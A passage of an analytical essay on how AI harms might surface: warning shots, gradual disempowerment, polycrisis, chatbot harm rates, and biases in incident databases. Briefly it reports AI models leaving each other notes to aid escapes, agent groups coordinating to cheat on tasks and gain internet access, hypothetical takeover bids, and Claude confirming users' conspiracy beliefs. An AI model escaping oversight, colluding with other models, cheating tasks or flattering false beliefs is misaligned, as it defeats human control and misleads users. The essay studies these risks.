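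| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful, since governments would be overwhelmed while AI development went on |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to share a single moment of alarm | Yes |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Yes |
| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful, since scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19 |
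| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, since AI would also help to develop treatments |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready | Depends on work done beforehand |

The eight conditions are hard to meet together. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the difficulty, because an event that kills many people is more likely to meet several conditions at once, and a series of events could meet all eight even if no single event did. But great harm alone is clearly not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even after Covid-19, which many people thought might have come from a laboratory leak, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

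Technical damage is also a poor predictor of public alarm. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company suspended deliveries anyway, causing queues for petrol that led the White House to intervene.

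Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to waiting for warning shots. They argue that hoping for a disaster is callous and that a disaster teaches people little unless they already understand the danger. One of them imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. The news would come out one hospital at a time, and one hospital might blame a power cut while another blamed a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the true cause, most people would have settled on some other explanation or lost interest. If this is right, campaigners should do the same work to persuade people whether or not they expect a warning shot. Others reply that public attention comes in bursts, so having policies ready for the next burst is worthwhile.

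Engineers could also misread an event. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't trace and fix failures in this way, because nobody understands well enough how a model works internally. The companies retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. If they are right, even an event that everyone took seriously might not make the next system safer.

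Reactions to the Hugging Face attack support some of this pessimism. One finding was that the models had left each other notes to help with future escapes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this a "red-alert moment", but reports that a post about it on the social network Bluesky drew many hostile replies. But *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports a burst of activity from both AI companies and government officials. It is too early to tell whether that will lead to lasting changes.

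### What would count against the view

No observation made before a takeover could refute the claim that an AI able to win would not fail first. The claims about patience and the narrow range are easier to test. If a capable AI made a serious bid for power and failed, that would count against both, especially if it happened more than once. So would several years in which AI systems could do frightening damage but people could still reliably stop them. If engineers found the cause of a dangerous behaviour in one model and their fix still worked in much stronger ones, that would undermine the claim that weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones.

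Kokotajlo's 2020 version does fairly well by this standard, since he described the event he thought unlikely and said how many people's minds it would have to change. Yudkowsky and Soares's version is harder to test. They wrote in 2025 that more and stronger warning signs might come, so the incidents of 2026 do not contradict them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), they and Duncan Sabien describe how groups of AI agents coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. Someone who expects harms to rise in stages could cite the same events as early stages.

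Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in an essay known for its charge of "unfalsifiable" doom, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. Asterisk's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, calls both authors "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence doesn't change their minds. The charge is fair against the bare claim that the worst catastrophe would come without smaller ones first, though a claim that nobody can test in advance may still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of it by saying how long they expect the dangerous range to last, and how many failed bids for power would persuade them that AI systems are less patient than they think.

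## The view that damage accumulates without one large event

A third group of researchers doubts that harms from AI have to lead to a single worst event. Most people who expect visible stages or a sudden takeover imagine such an event. Suppose AI products cost 300 million people an average of $200 a year through bad advice, lost wages and time spent fixing mistakes. The total would be $60 billion a year, above the threshold that Trout and colleagues set for a societal-scale risk. But the largest single loss might be a few thousand dollars, so anyone searching for ever larger incidents would find nothing unusual.

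Emergencies also draw attention away from slow damage. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which governments keep rescuing sectors that are visibly collapsing, while nobody acts as people's role in the economy shrinks each year. This is a scenario, not evidence, but incident databases have a similar bias towards separate events.

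### Accumulative risk, polycrisis and gradual disempowerment

The view has three main versions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligence causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions that wear down society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually, a shock that a more resilient society might have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

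Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can attack power grids with hacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments that few people trust fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

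A simple model shows why a record of shocks could miss the danger. If the chance of a shock bigger than size *s* in any year is 1/*s*, a society that can absorb a shock of 100 has a 1% chance of collapse each year. If years of disruption weaken it until it can absorb only 10, the chance rises to 10%, even though shocks are no larger or more frequent than before. However, Kasirzadeh's own scenario needs an enormous cyberattack to start the collapse. Everyone would notice the attack, but a search for large events would miss the weakening beforehand.

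The second version comes from Bales (2025), a philosopher at the University of Oxford, in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. Bales claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that the combined result will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cost £100 million by itself and a disinformation campaign £50 million. If they happened together, and patients ignored emergency instructions because they no longer believed official messages, the cost might be £400 million. The interaction would account for £250 million of that, which separate records of the two harms could easily miss.

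Bales describes four ways in which AI harms could leave society less able to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated emergencies could use up the capacity of governments and hospitals, as Covid-19 did in Britain. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to fix the problem. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

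A society in this condition might end up with power in very few hands, or with AI systems making most of its important decisions. A hostile AI could also defeat it more easily, so someone who fears an AI takeover has reason to worry about polycrisis too. But Bales concedes that interactions can reduce harm, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. He sets these cases aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. His argument supports taking a polycrisis seriously, but he does not estimate how likely one is.

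Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The argument then has four steps:

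1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, and organisations that refuse to use it lose out to those that do.
2. Institutions need people less, so they have less reason to serve them, and strikes, boycotts and votes lose force.
3. The loss spreads, for instance when companies spend their AI profits on lobbying for rules that favour more automation.
4. People can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

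States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent for the second step, because they rely less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. No AI has to misbehave for this to happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of many, often rational, local decisions to delegate. For example, a ministry that uses AI to check benefit claims may save money and make fewer mistakes, and so may the many ministries that copy it.

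Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence while the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. Some remedies would only shift the problem from one part of society to another. For example, if a government supports everyone who loses a job to AI, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

| Version | What builds up | How it ends | What incident records would miss |
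|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | Disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover | A shock sets off an irreversible collapse | The weakening before the shock |
| Polycrisis | Separate harms that worsen one another | Extreme concentration of power, AI in charge of most decisions, or an easier AI takeover | The extra harm from the interaction |
| Gradual disempowerment | Tasks and decisions that no longer need people | People permanently lose influence over institutions | Possibly all of it |

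Only gradual disempowerment can do without a large event altogether. Accumulative risk ends with one, and a polycrisis may include several.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

None of these three papers measures the process it describes. The closest large-scale data come from AI companies and cover only conversations between chatbots and individual users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". OpenAI did not publish a user total with these figures, but its chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis*. At that total, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week, the number the Australian Psychological Society gives in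 *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but OpenAI counts those separately. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

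Rare conditions are hard to count accurately. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in crisis, and a detection system finds every such user but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about ten people who are not in crisis for each person who is. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

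Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of an organised conspiracy, or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges.

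Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the severe rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Another Claude model assigned the ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of them were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that humans rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would count as agreement.

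OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so the two figures are not directly comparable, although they are close. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the severe ones occurred at random, 0.076% of conversations would affect about 0.76% of users each week. If the severe conversations all came from a few heavy users, the share of users affected would be far smaller. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many conversations each person has and how the severe ones are distributed among users.

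The 1.5 million conversations come from little more than a week, so they can't show a trend. To look for one, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, such as relationships and health, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise.

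The rise may still have little to do with Claude's behavior. As models improve, users have fewer basic errors to complain about, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of those they rate. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started sending feedback. Anthropic says it can't pinpoint the cause.

Neither company's figures show that a chatbot harmed anyone. OpenAI's estimate covers users who appear to be in crisis, some of whom would have been in crisis anyway. Anthropic's figures measure only the risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues did find signs that some users had acted on what Claude told them, for instance by ending a relationship or sending a message they regretted. But they saw each conversation in isolation and couldn't know what the person would otherwise have done.

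One result supports the idea that damage could build up unnoticed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but stayed high when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on complaints to find problems would therefore miss many of these conversations.

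The figures are much less informative about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether institutions still need people, and even a steep rise in unhealthy chatbot conversations would not show whether they do.

### Why an event-based alarm sounds always or never

Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a standing condition, with no clear start or end. But most reporting rules require a report when a specified event occurs, such as a death or a harm that crosses a border.

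If a rule made OpenAI report every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the company would send almost one report a second, and people would soon stop reading them. California's law has the opposite problem, because its definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of harm that a single incident must reach. Half a million troubled conversations a week would never reach it if each one was a separate incident.

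Regulators could treat related cases as one. The European Union already requires financial firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues used a similar rule when they tested their criteria on ten AI incidents. With the cases grouped, psychological harm from chatbots was serious enough to meet the criteria. But new cases join the group every day, so it would continue to meet the criteria whether the problem was getting better or worse.

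### Alarms that respond to a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues instead propose tolerance-based monitoring, which raises an alarm when a harm changes abnormally rather than whenever it is present. Companies would first agree on what to count, since psychosis and disempowerment potential overlap but differ. They would then measure it continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, they or a regulator would decide how large a change to tolerate.

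Suppose a chatbot company checks a random sample of one million users every week and usually flags 700 of them, or 0.07%, which is its baseline. Chance typically moves this count by about √700, or 26, in either direction. The company sets its tolerance at three times that amount, so more than 780 flagged users trigger an alarm. Then the true rate starts to rise by 1% a week.

The company also has to choose whether to keep the original baseline or update it, for example by averaging the previous eight weeks. The table shows how the two methods would respond, ignoring random variation in the weekly counts.

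| Week | Users flagged per million | Limit with a fixed baseline | Limit with an eight-week baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707 | 780 | 780 |
| 11 | 781 | 780 (breach) | 829 |
| 52 | 1,174 | 780 (breach) | 1,224 |

The alarm sounds in week 11 with a fixed baseline but never with the updated one. Although the rate rises by 68% over the year, the updated limit rises along with it. An updated baseline is good at catching sudden jumps, but detecting the slow growth that concerns proponents of this view requires a fixed one.

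Even with a fixed baseline, the harm that existed when measurement began counts as normal. If 0.07% was already too high, the alarm would not go off as long as that figure stayed the same. One precedent that Gomez and colleagues cite avoids this problem. The Bank of England makes firms define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, which is an absolute limit rather than a change from the usual level. The total needs a limit as well as the rate, because total harm also rises with use.

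A breach is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chatbot did anything. The company might have changed its detection system or attracted a different group of users. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A company that improves its detection would need to run the old and new systems side by side for a while to tell a real increase from better counting.

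### Whether any social trend would count as AI harm

Critics can object that this view sets no clear limit on which harms count as damage from AI. Loneliness, political distrust and falling wages all have many causes, and someone determined to blame AI could include them all. The objection is strongest when a writer lists worrying trends and shows only that AI use rose at the same time.

Part of the answer is to say in advance what doesn't count as harm, which Sharma and colleagues do fairly well. Under their definition, neither a change in behaviour nor the loss of a skill is disempowering in itself. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because GPS works better has lost nothing that matters for seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. Kulveit and colleagues are further from such a rule, and list as an open question how to tell helpful uses of AI from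 harmful displacement of people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people would fight back. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects protest, political conflict and abrupt changes of direction, some of them before the most advanced AI arrives.

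Both papers give some attention to how societies might resist or recover from the damage. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments could restrain markets, though they conclude that this might backfire. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and the outcome depends on it because damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people repair it.

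To be falsifiable, this view would need to specify a quantity to measure, a mechanism, and a point past which recovery fails. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several quantities, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. A researcher might choose the share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work.

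The mechanism has to predict something that other explanations do not. If governments neglect people whose taxes they no longer need, policy should follow public opinion less closely in countries where AI has cut the share of revenue that comes from those taxes than in similar countries where it has not. In a polycrisis, a cyberattack on hospitals should do more damage where disinformation is already widespread, even when the attacks and the hospitals are similar. If the damage is no greater there, the claim that these two harms interact is probably wrong.

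The point after which recovery is no longer possible is the hardest to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people who survive as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. A fall in influence alone would not meet this definition, because voters and governments have often regained powers they had lost. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave locating such tipping points to future research.

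Researchers could still measure whether recovery is getting harder. A tax office that keeps 2,000 trained auditors could probably go back to human audits within months if its AI system failed or voters wanted it gone. An office that had dismissed its last auditor ten years earlier might have nobody left to train new ones. Regular exercises in which such offices ran without AI for a week would show how much they could still do. If the exercises kept going well as AI took over more of the work, that would be evidence against the claim that people are losing the means to take back control.

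## The view that rising counts mainly reflect wider use and reporting

Sceptics argue that the number of reported AI incidents has risen mainly because more people use AI and more journalists write about its failures. People who think AI is becoming more dangerous often cite the same rise as evidence. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. The database relies on volunteers to submit news stories about AI going wrong, and it combines stories about the same event into one incident. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that greater media scrutiny accounts for part of the increase.

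Their argument starts from a simple identity:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

Reporting probability is the chance that an incident appears in the data. The "expected" number of reports is the average, and the actual number varies around it by chance.

For example, many doctors now use AI to write up their appointments, and in one Australian case the AI wrongly recorded that a patient used illegal drugs. The invented figures below show how reports of such errors could triple while the incident rate halves.

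| | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments (exposure) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Serious errors per million appointments (incident rate) | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
| Serious errors that happen | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Share that reach the database (reporting probability) | 5% | 7.5% | × 1.5 |
| Expected reports | 50 | 150 | × 3 |

Reports would also triple if the AI became three times as error-prone while use and reporting stayed the same. Someone with only the reports could not tell the two cases apart.

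The AI in the table has become safer per appointment, but twice as many patients suffer a serious error. A sceptic who says that the rise "only" reflects wider use and reporting is therefore right that the risk to each patient hasn't grown, but overlooks the increase in total harm.

### How incidents go unreported

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes reporting as a funnel with six steps. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, keep a record of it and get that record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, about 12% of incidents would be counted. If each chance rose to 80%, about 26% would be counted, so the count would more than double with no change in harm.

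Databases are much more likely to record some harms than others. According to the same paper, they are likely to include dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer with the money and confidence to complain. They would probably miss a credit-scoring system that penalised certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, especially if the lender replaced it before anyone noticed the pattern.

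Counts also depend on who publishes the reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gets its largest share of records from one research website. It warns that none of its counts estimates how common such failures are. If that website hired two more investigators, the catalogue would probably grow faster even if agents behaved as before.

The date of an incident can also be misleading. The front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, shows that in September 2026 editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife, although the news report was from October 2022. A chart based on when editors add each case would count it as a 2026 incident.

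Companies' financial filings fill few of the gaps. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from the database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's main filings for the next 12 months. Chincholikar and Chawla could identify only four of the incidents (1.3%) in those filings. Three more appeared only through a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the company had written in general terms about the same kind of technology or harm, and for the other 22 it had written nothing relevant.

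Most of the incidents that did appear had cost the company a lot of money or led to formal legal action. For example, the property company Zillow lost about $304 million, and Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business, lost about $478 million. Severe harm to other people did not clearly make disclosure more likely. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and four of the 215 mildest, but with so few cases the study had only a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

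These results do not show that companies broke the law. US rules require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can ruin someone's life without mattering to shareholders in a company the size of Alphabet. The study also can't show how many incidents stay secret, because all 307 were already public.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, drew on three databases and found much the same. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. Companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of wider social harms, such as a change to Google's search results that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites.

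Under-reporting alone does not explain a rising count. If 2% of incidents were recorded every year, reports would grow as fast as incidents. The sceptics' explanation requires the share of incidents reported to have risen, and there is much less evidence for that than for under-reporting. Atherton's comment supports it, but Trout and colleagues suspect that the opposite effect is stronger, because journalists lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. If they are right, incidents are increasing faster than reports.

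### Driverless cars in California

California has a much more complete record of driverless-car collisions than news coverage provides. Companies that test driverless cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with 75 driverless-car incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected from the news between July 2014 and February 2025. The state had 793 collision reports, so the news-based record included at most about one collision in ten.

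Monthly news counts tracked the state's figures only weakly, which suggests they are not a good guide to danger. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the series by two months, because news stories often appear late, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still easily be chance.

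Abraham and colleagues then used each source separately to assign every month to one of their six phases. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would happen by luck, so they calculated a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each source kept its own mix of phases but assigned them to months at random. Here it was 9.7%, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the news reports gave almost no information about which phase the state's records showed.

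Part of the disagreement comes from how few incidents reached the news. Abraham and colleagues compare 85 months, although their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so their rules labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The state's records never received that label, so those months could not match. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is better than the overall kappa would imply, but still poor.

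News coverage and danger moved in opposite directions most clearly after October 2023, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions in the state's records fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But the suspension attracted a lot of coverage, and the average risk score based on news reports was higher in the next six months than in the previous six. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the score did not fall even though Cruise had suspended its operations.

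Abraham and colleagues also divided the news-based incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell over this period, but a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274). Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so the data are consistent with both cars becoming safer and no improvement.

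The per-mile figure also has problems that a smaller p-value would not fix. The miles are all from California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. And because the incidents come from news reports, the rate would fall if journalists stopped covering minor crashes. Dividing California's collision reports by the same miles would be a better test.

Abraham and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. They also tried to reason as a panel of experts might, using only the news reports and general knowledge of the industry. This worked quite well for spotting when companies started or stopped driving in California. But they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so more incidents had to mean more miles. That assumption is plausible for driverless cars, but sceptics can't use reasoning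 based on it as evidence that danger is not rising.

### Deepfakes and the problem of measuring use

No government keeps a similar record of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, usually of real people. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. They estimated the expected number of incidents each month based on the availability of deepfake software and how many people searched Google for "deepfake". They then used an algorithm to look for dates when the gap between actual and expected incidents shifted.

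The paper found a lasting rise from March 2022. Incidents averaged fewer than about one every three months before then and 6.5 a month over the next 43 months. According to the paper, the harm stayed at this higher level but never entered the outbreak phase.

Deepfake incidents rose by more than wider availability and public attention would predict, which is evidence against the sceptics if the study measured exposure well. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues instead used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star works much like a bookmark. They added up the stars for eight deepfake programs, gradually reducing each star's weight so that it counted half as much after two years.

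Stars show interest in a program but may have little to do with how much people use it. A fraudster can make thousands of fake videos with a program they never starred, and someone who uses a commercial app may never visit GitHub. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, none of which would have added a star to the eight programs.

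Giving old stars less weight can also make the incident rate appear to rise when it hasn't. If programmers stopped starring, or bookmarking, the programs for two years, measured exposure would halve. A steady number of incidents would then look like a doubling of the rate, even if people used the programs as much as before.

The most recent results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Incidents averaged 13.2 a month between February and September 2025, the highest rate in any period of the study. But the programs had gained so many stars that the adjusted level was back near its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger had eased or the number of stars had just grown faster than incidents.

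Other ways of discounting old stars still produced a low period followed by a high one, but the date of the main break moved to September 2021 or February 2022. Dividing the data into more periods put the start of the high period in January 2023, when the raw number of incidents also surged. The increase therefore seems real, at least in the reports, but its timing is uncertain. All these tests relied on stars, so they can't show whether stars are a good measure of use.

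Abraham and colleagues also wrongly link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Both programs date from 2023, too late to have caused it. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, gives 17 August 2023 as the date FaceFusion's GitHub page was created.

The missing outbreak phase is also less surprising given how Abraham and colleagues assigned phases. They used the average for each long period, and a spike lasting a month or two would barely affect a 43-month average. The study is therefore weak evidence that deepfakes became a routine harm without first going through an outbreak.

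### The insurance study's incident and usage indices

For chatbots and other general-purpose AI, the best-known attempt to compare incidents with use is the one by Trout and colleagues. Their incident index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their usage index grew about 4.5-fold a year. Over two years, the ratio of incidents to use therefore changed by a factor of

(2 ÷ 4.5)² = 0.198

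which is a fall of about 80%. The unrounded figures give almost the same answer. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.26 times its own, so the ratio was 19.6% of what it had been.

Each index is an average of several series that start at 1 in 2023. The incident index combines generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, US-centred data on lawsuits, and two series based on what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, and the total number of tokens (small chunks of text) that AI models process. It also includes business spending on access to the models, which counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

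Trout and colleagues checked whether the result depended on any one series. When they left out each series in turn, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out two at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 cases, and the exception was at least partly due to missing data for 2023. The fall therefore does not depend much on which series are included, but these checks would not reveal a bias that affected most of them.

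The usage index may well exaggerate exposure. Newer models often work through a problem at length before answering, so they can use many times more tokens on a single question. Google also runs AI on ordinary searches, which adds tokens even when the user didn't choose to use AI. A twentyfold increase in measured use may therefore mean a much smaller increase in occasions for something to go wrong.

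The one comparison that uses a single company's data for both harms and use shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's count of content removals, complaints and reports to a child-protection centre grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The ratio fell by about 12%, compared with 56% a year for the main indices. Some of the growth in OpenAI's count may come from catching more misuse, so the true rate of harm per message could have fallen further. Still, the estimated improvement depends a lot on which data are used.

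Changes in reporting could also account for some of the fall. If the probability that an incident is reported had halved since 2023, the true incident rate would have fallen by about 60% instead of 80%. The reporting probability would have had to fall by about 80% to account for all of the improvement. That seems unlikely for the whole index, because companies' own counts don't depend on journalists, but Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing in the news-based series. Their incident index also mixes actual harm with allegations and with misuse that companies stopped.

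The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the analysis. The company has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance, as do the insurers and brokers that employ several of the co-authors. The report includes the arguments that a falling incident rate could persuade insurers that AI is safe enough to cover, and that the prospect of large losses could persuade businesses to buy that cover. These interests are no reason to reject the report's figures, which come mostly from public data, but researchers without a stake in the market should try to reproduce them.

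### Whether incidents are becoming more severe

Harm per use also depends on how severe the incidents are. If the incident rate had fallen by 80%, a fivefold rise in the average harm per incident would cancel the improvement. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing, but the lawsuits they cite are weak evidence about the average.

Abraham and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern in their driverless-car data. They gave each incident a weight of 1 if it was negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe. The unweighted number of incidents showed no clear trend (p = 0.775), but the weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). This rise is not statistically significant by the usual standard, though it is closer to significance than the per-mile decline that sceptics might cite.

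The weighted series has serious flaws. All but three of the 75 incidents (96%) were negligible or minor. One of the three involved the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and another was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Only the third, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, was a crash involving a driverless car.

The severity ratings came from a field about national security, and they also left two famous fatal crashes out of the top category, "severe". These were the 2016 Tesla crash and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Giving each a weight of 50 would add more than 90 points to a series that totals 180. Both happened in the first half of the period, so the upward trend would probably disappear or reverse. The car data therefore provide very little evidence that incidents are getting worse.

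Neither paper shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The sceptics' case is strongest when they claim only that incident counts can't show this either. The claim that AI is becoming safer needs separate evidence. People who expect a sudden AI takeover could agree with the narrower claim, since they also think a record of small harms reveals little about the worst case.

Wider use itself also adds to the danger. Suppose each use of AI carries the same tiny chance of starting a catastrophe. If that chance fell by 80% while use grew 20-fold, the expected number of catastrophes a year would still quadruple.

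### Data that would separate use, reporting and danger

California's rules for driverless cars come closest to what researchers need, because they produce both a measure of use and a collision count that does not depend on news coverage. If collisions per mile rose while the reporting rules and the mix of roads stayed the same, sceptics could not attribute the increase to more driving or publicity. Chatbot companies could publish comparable figures, but they would have to break them down by type of use, because a million requests for recipes create much less opportunity for serious harm than a million questions about medication.

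Mandatory reporting can also raise the count. Booth notes that the European Union and California now require AI developers to report incidents, but only the most serious ones. Reports to regulators will increase when such a requirement takes effect, whether or not AI has become more dangerous, so researchers would need to keep the older counts going for a few years and compare them with the new reports.

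The reporting probability is the hardest part of the identity to measure, but random checks could estimate it. Suppose reviewers compare 100,000 randomly chosen AI medical notes with recordings of the appointments and find 40 serious errors. If two of those errors reached a public database, the estimated reporting probability would be about 5%, with a wide margin of error because it is based on only 40 errors. Repeating the check each year would show whether reporting had changed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends working with the organisations that use AI, because their internal audits can supply totals that public databases lack.

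A cheaper way to estimate the total number of incidents is to compare two databases. If one has 200 incidents, the other has 300 and they share 60, then the second contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is about 1,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and releasing animals, then seeing how many marked ones they catch again. But the method assumes that the two lists are independent, and AI incident databases often rely on the same news stories, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

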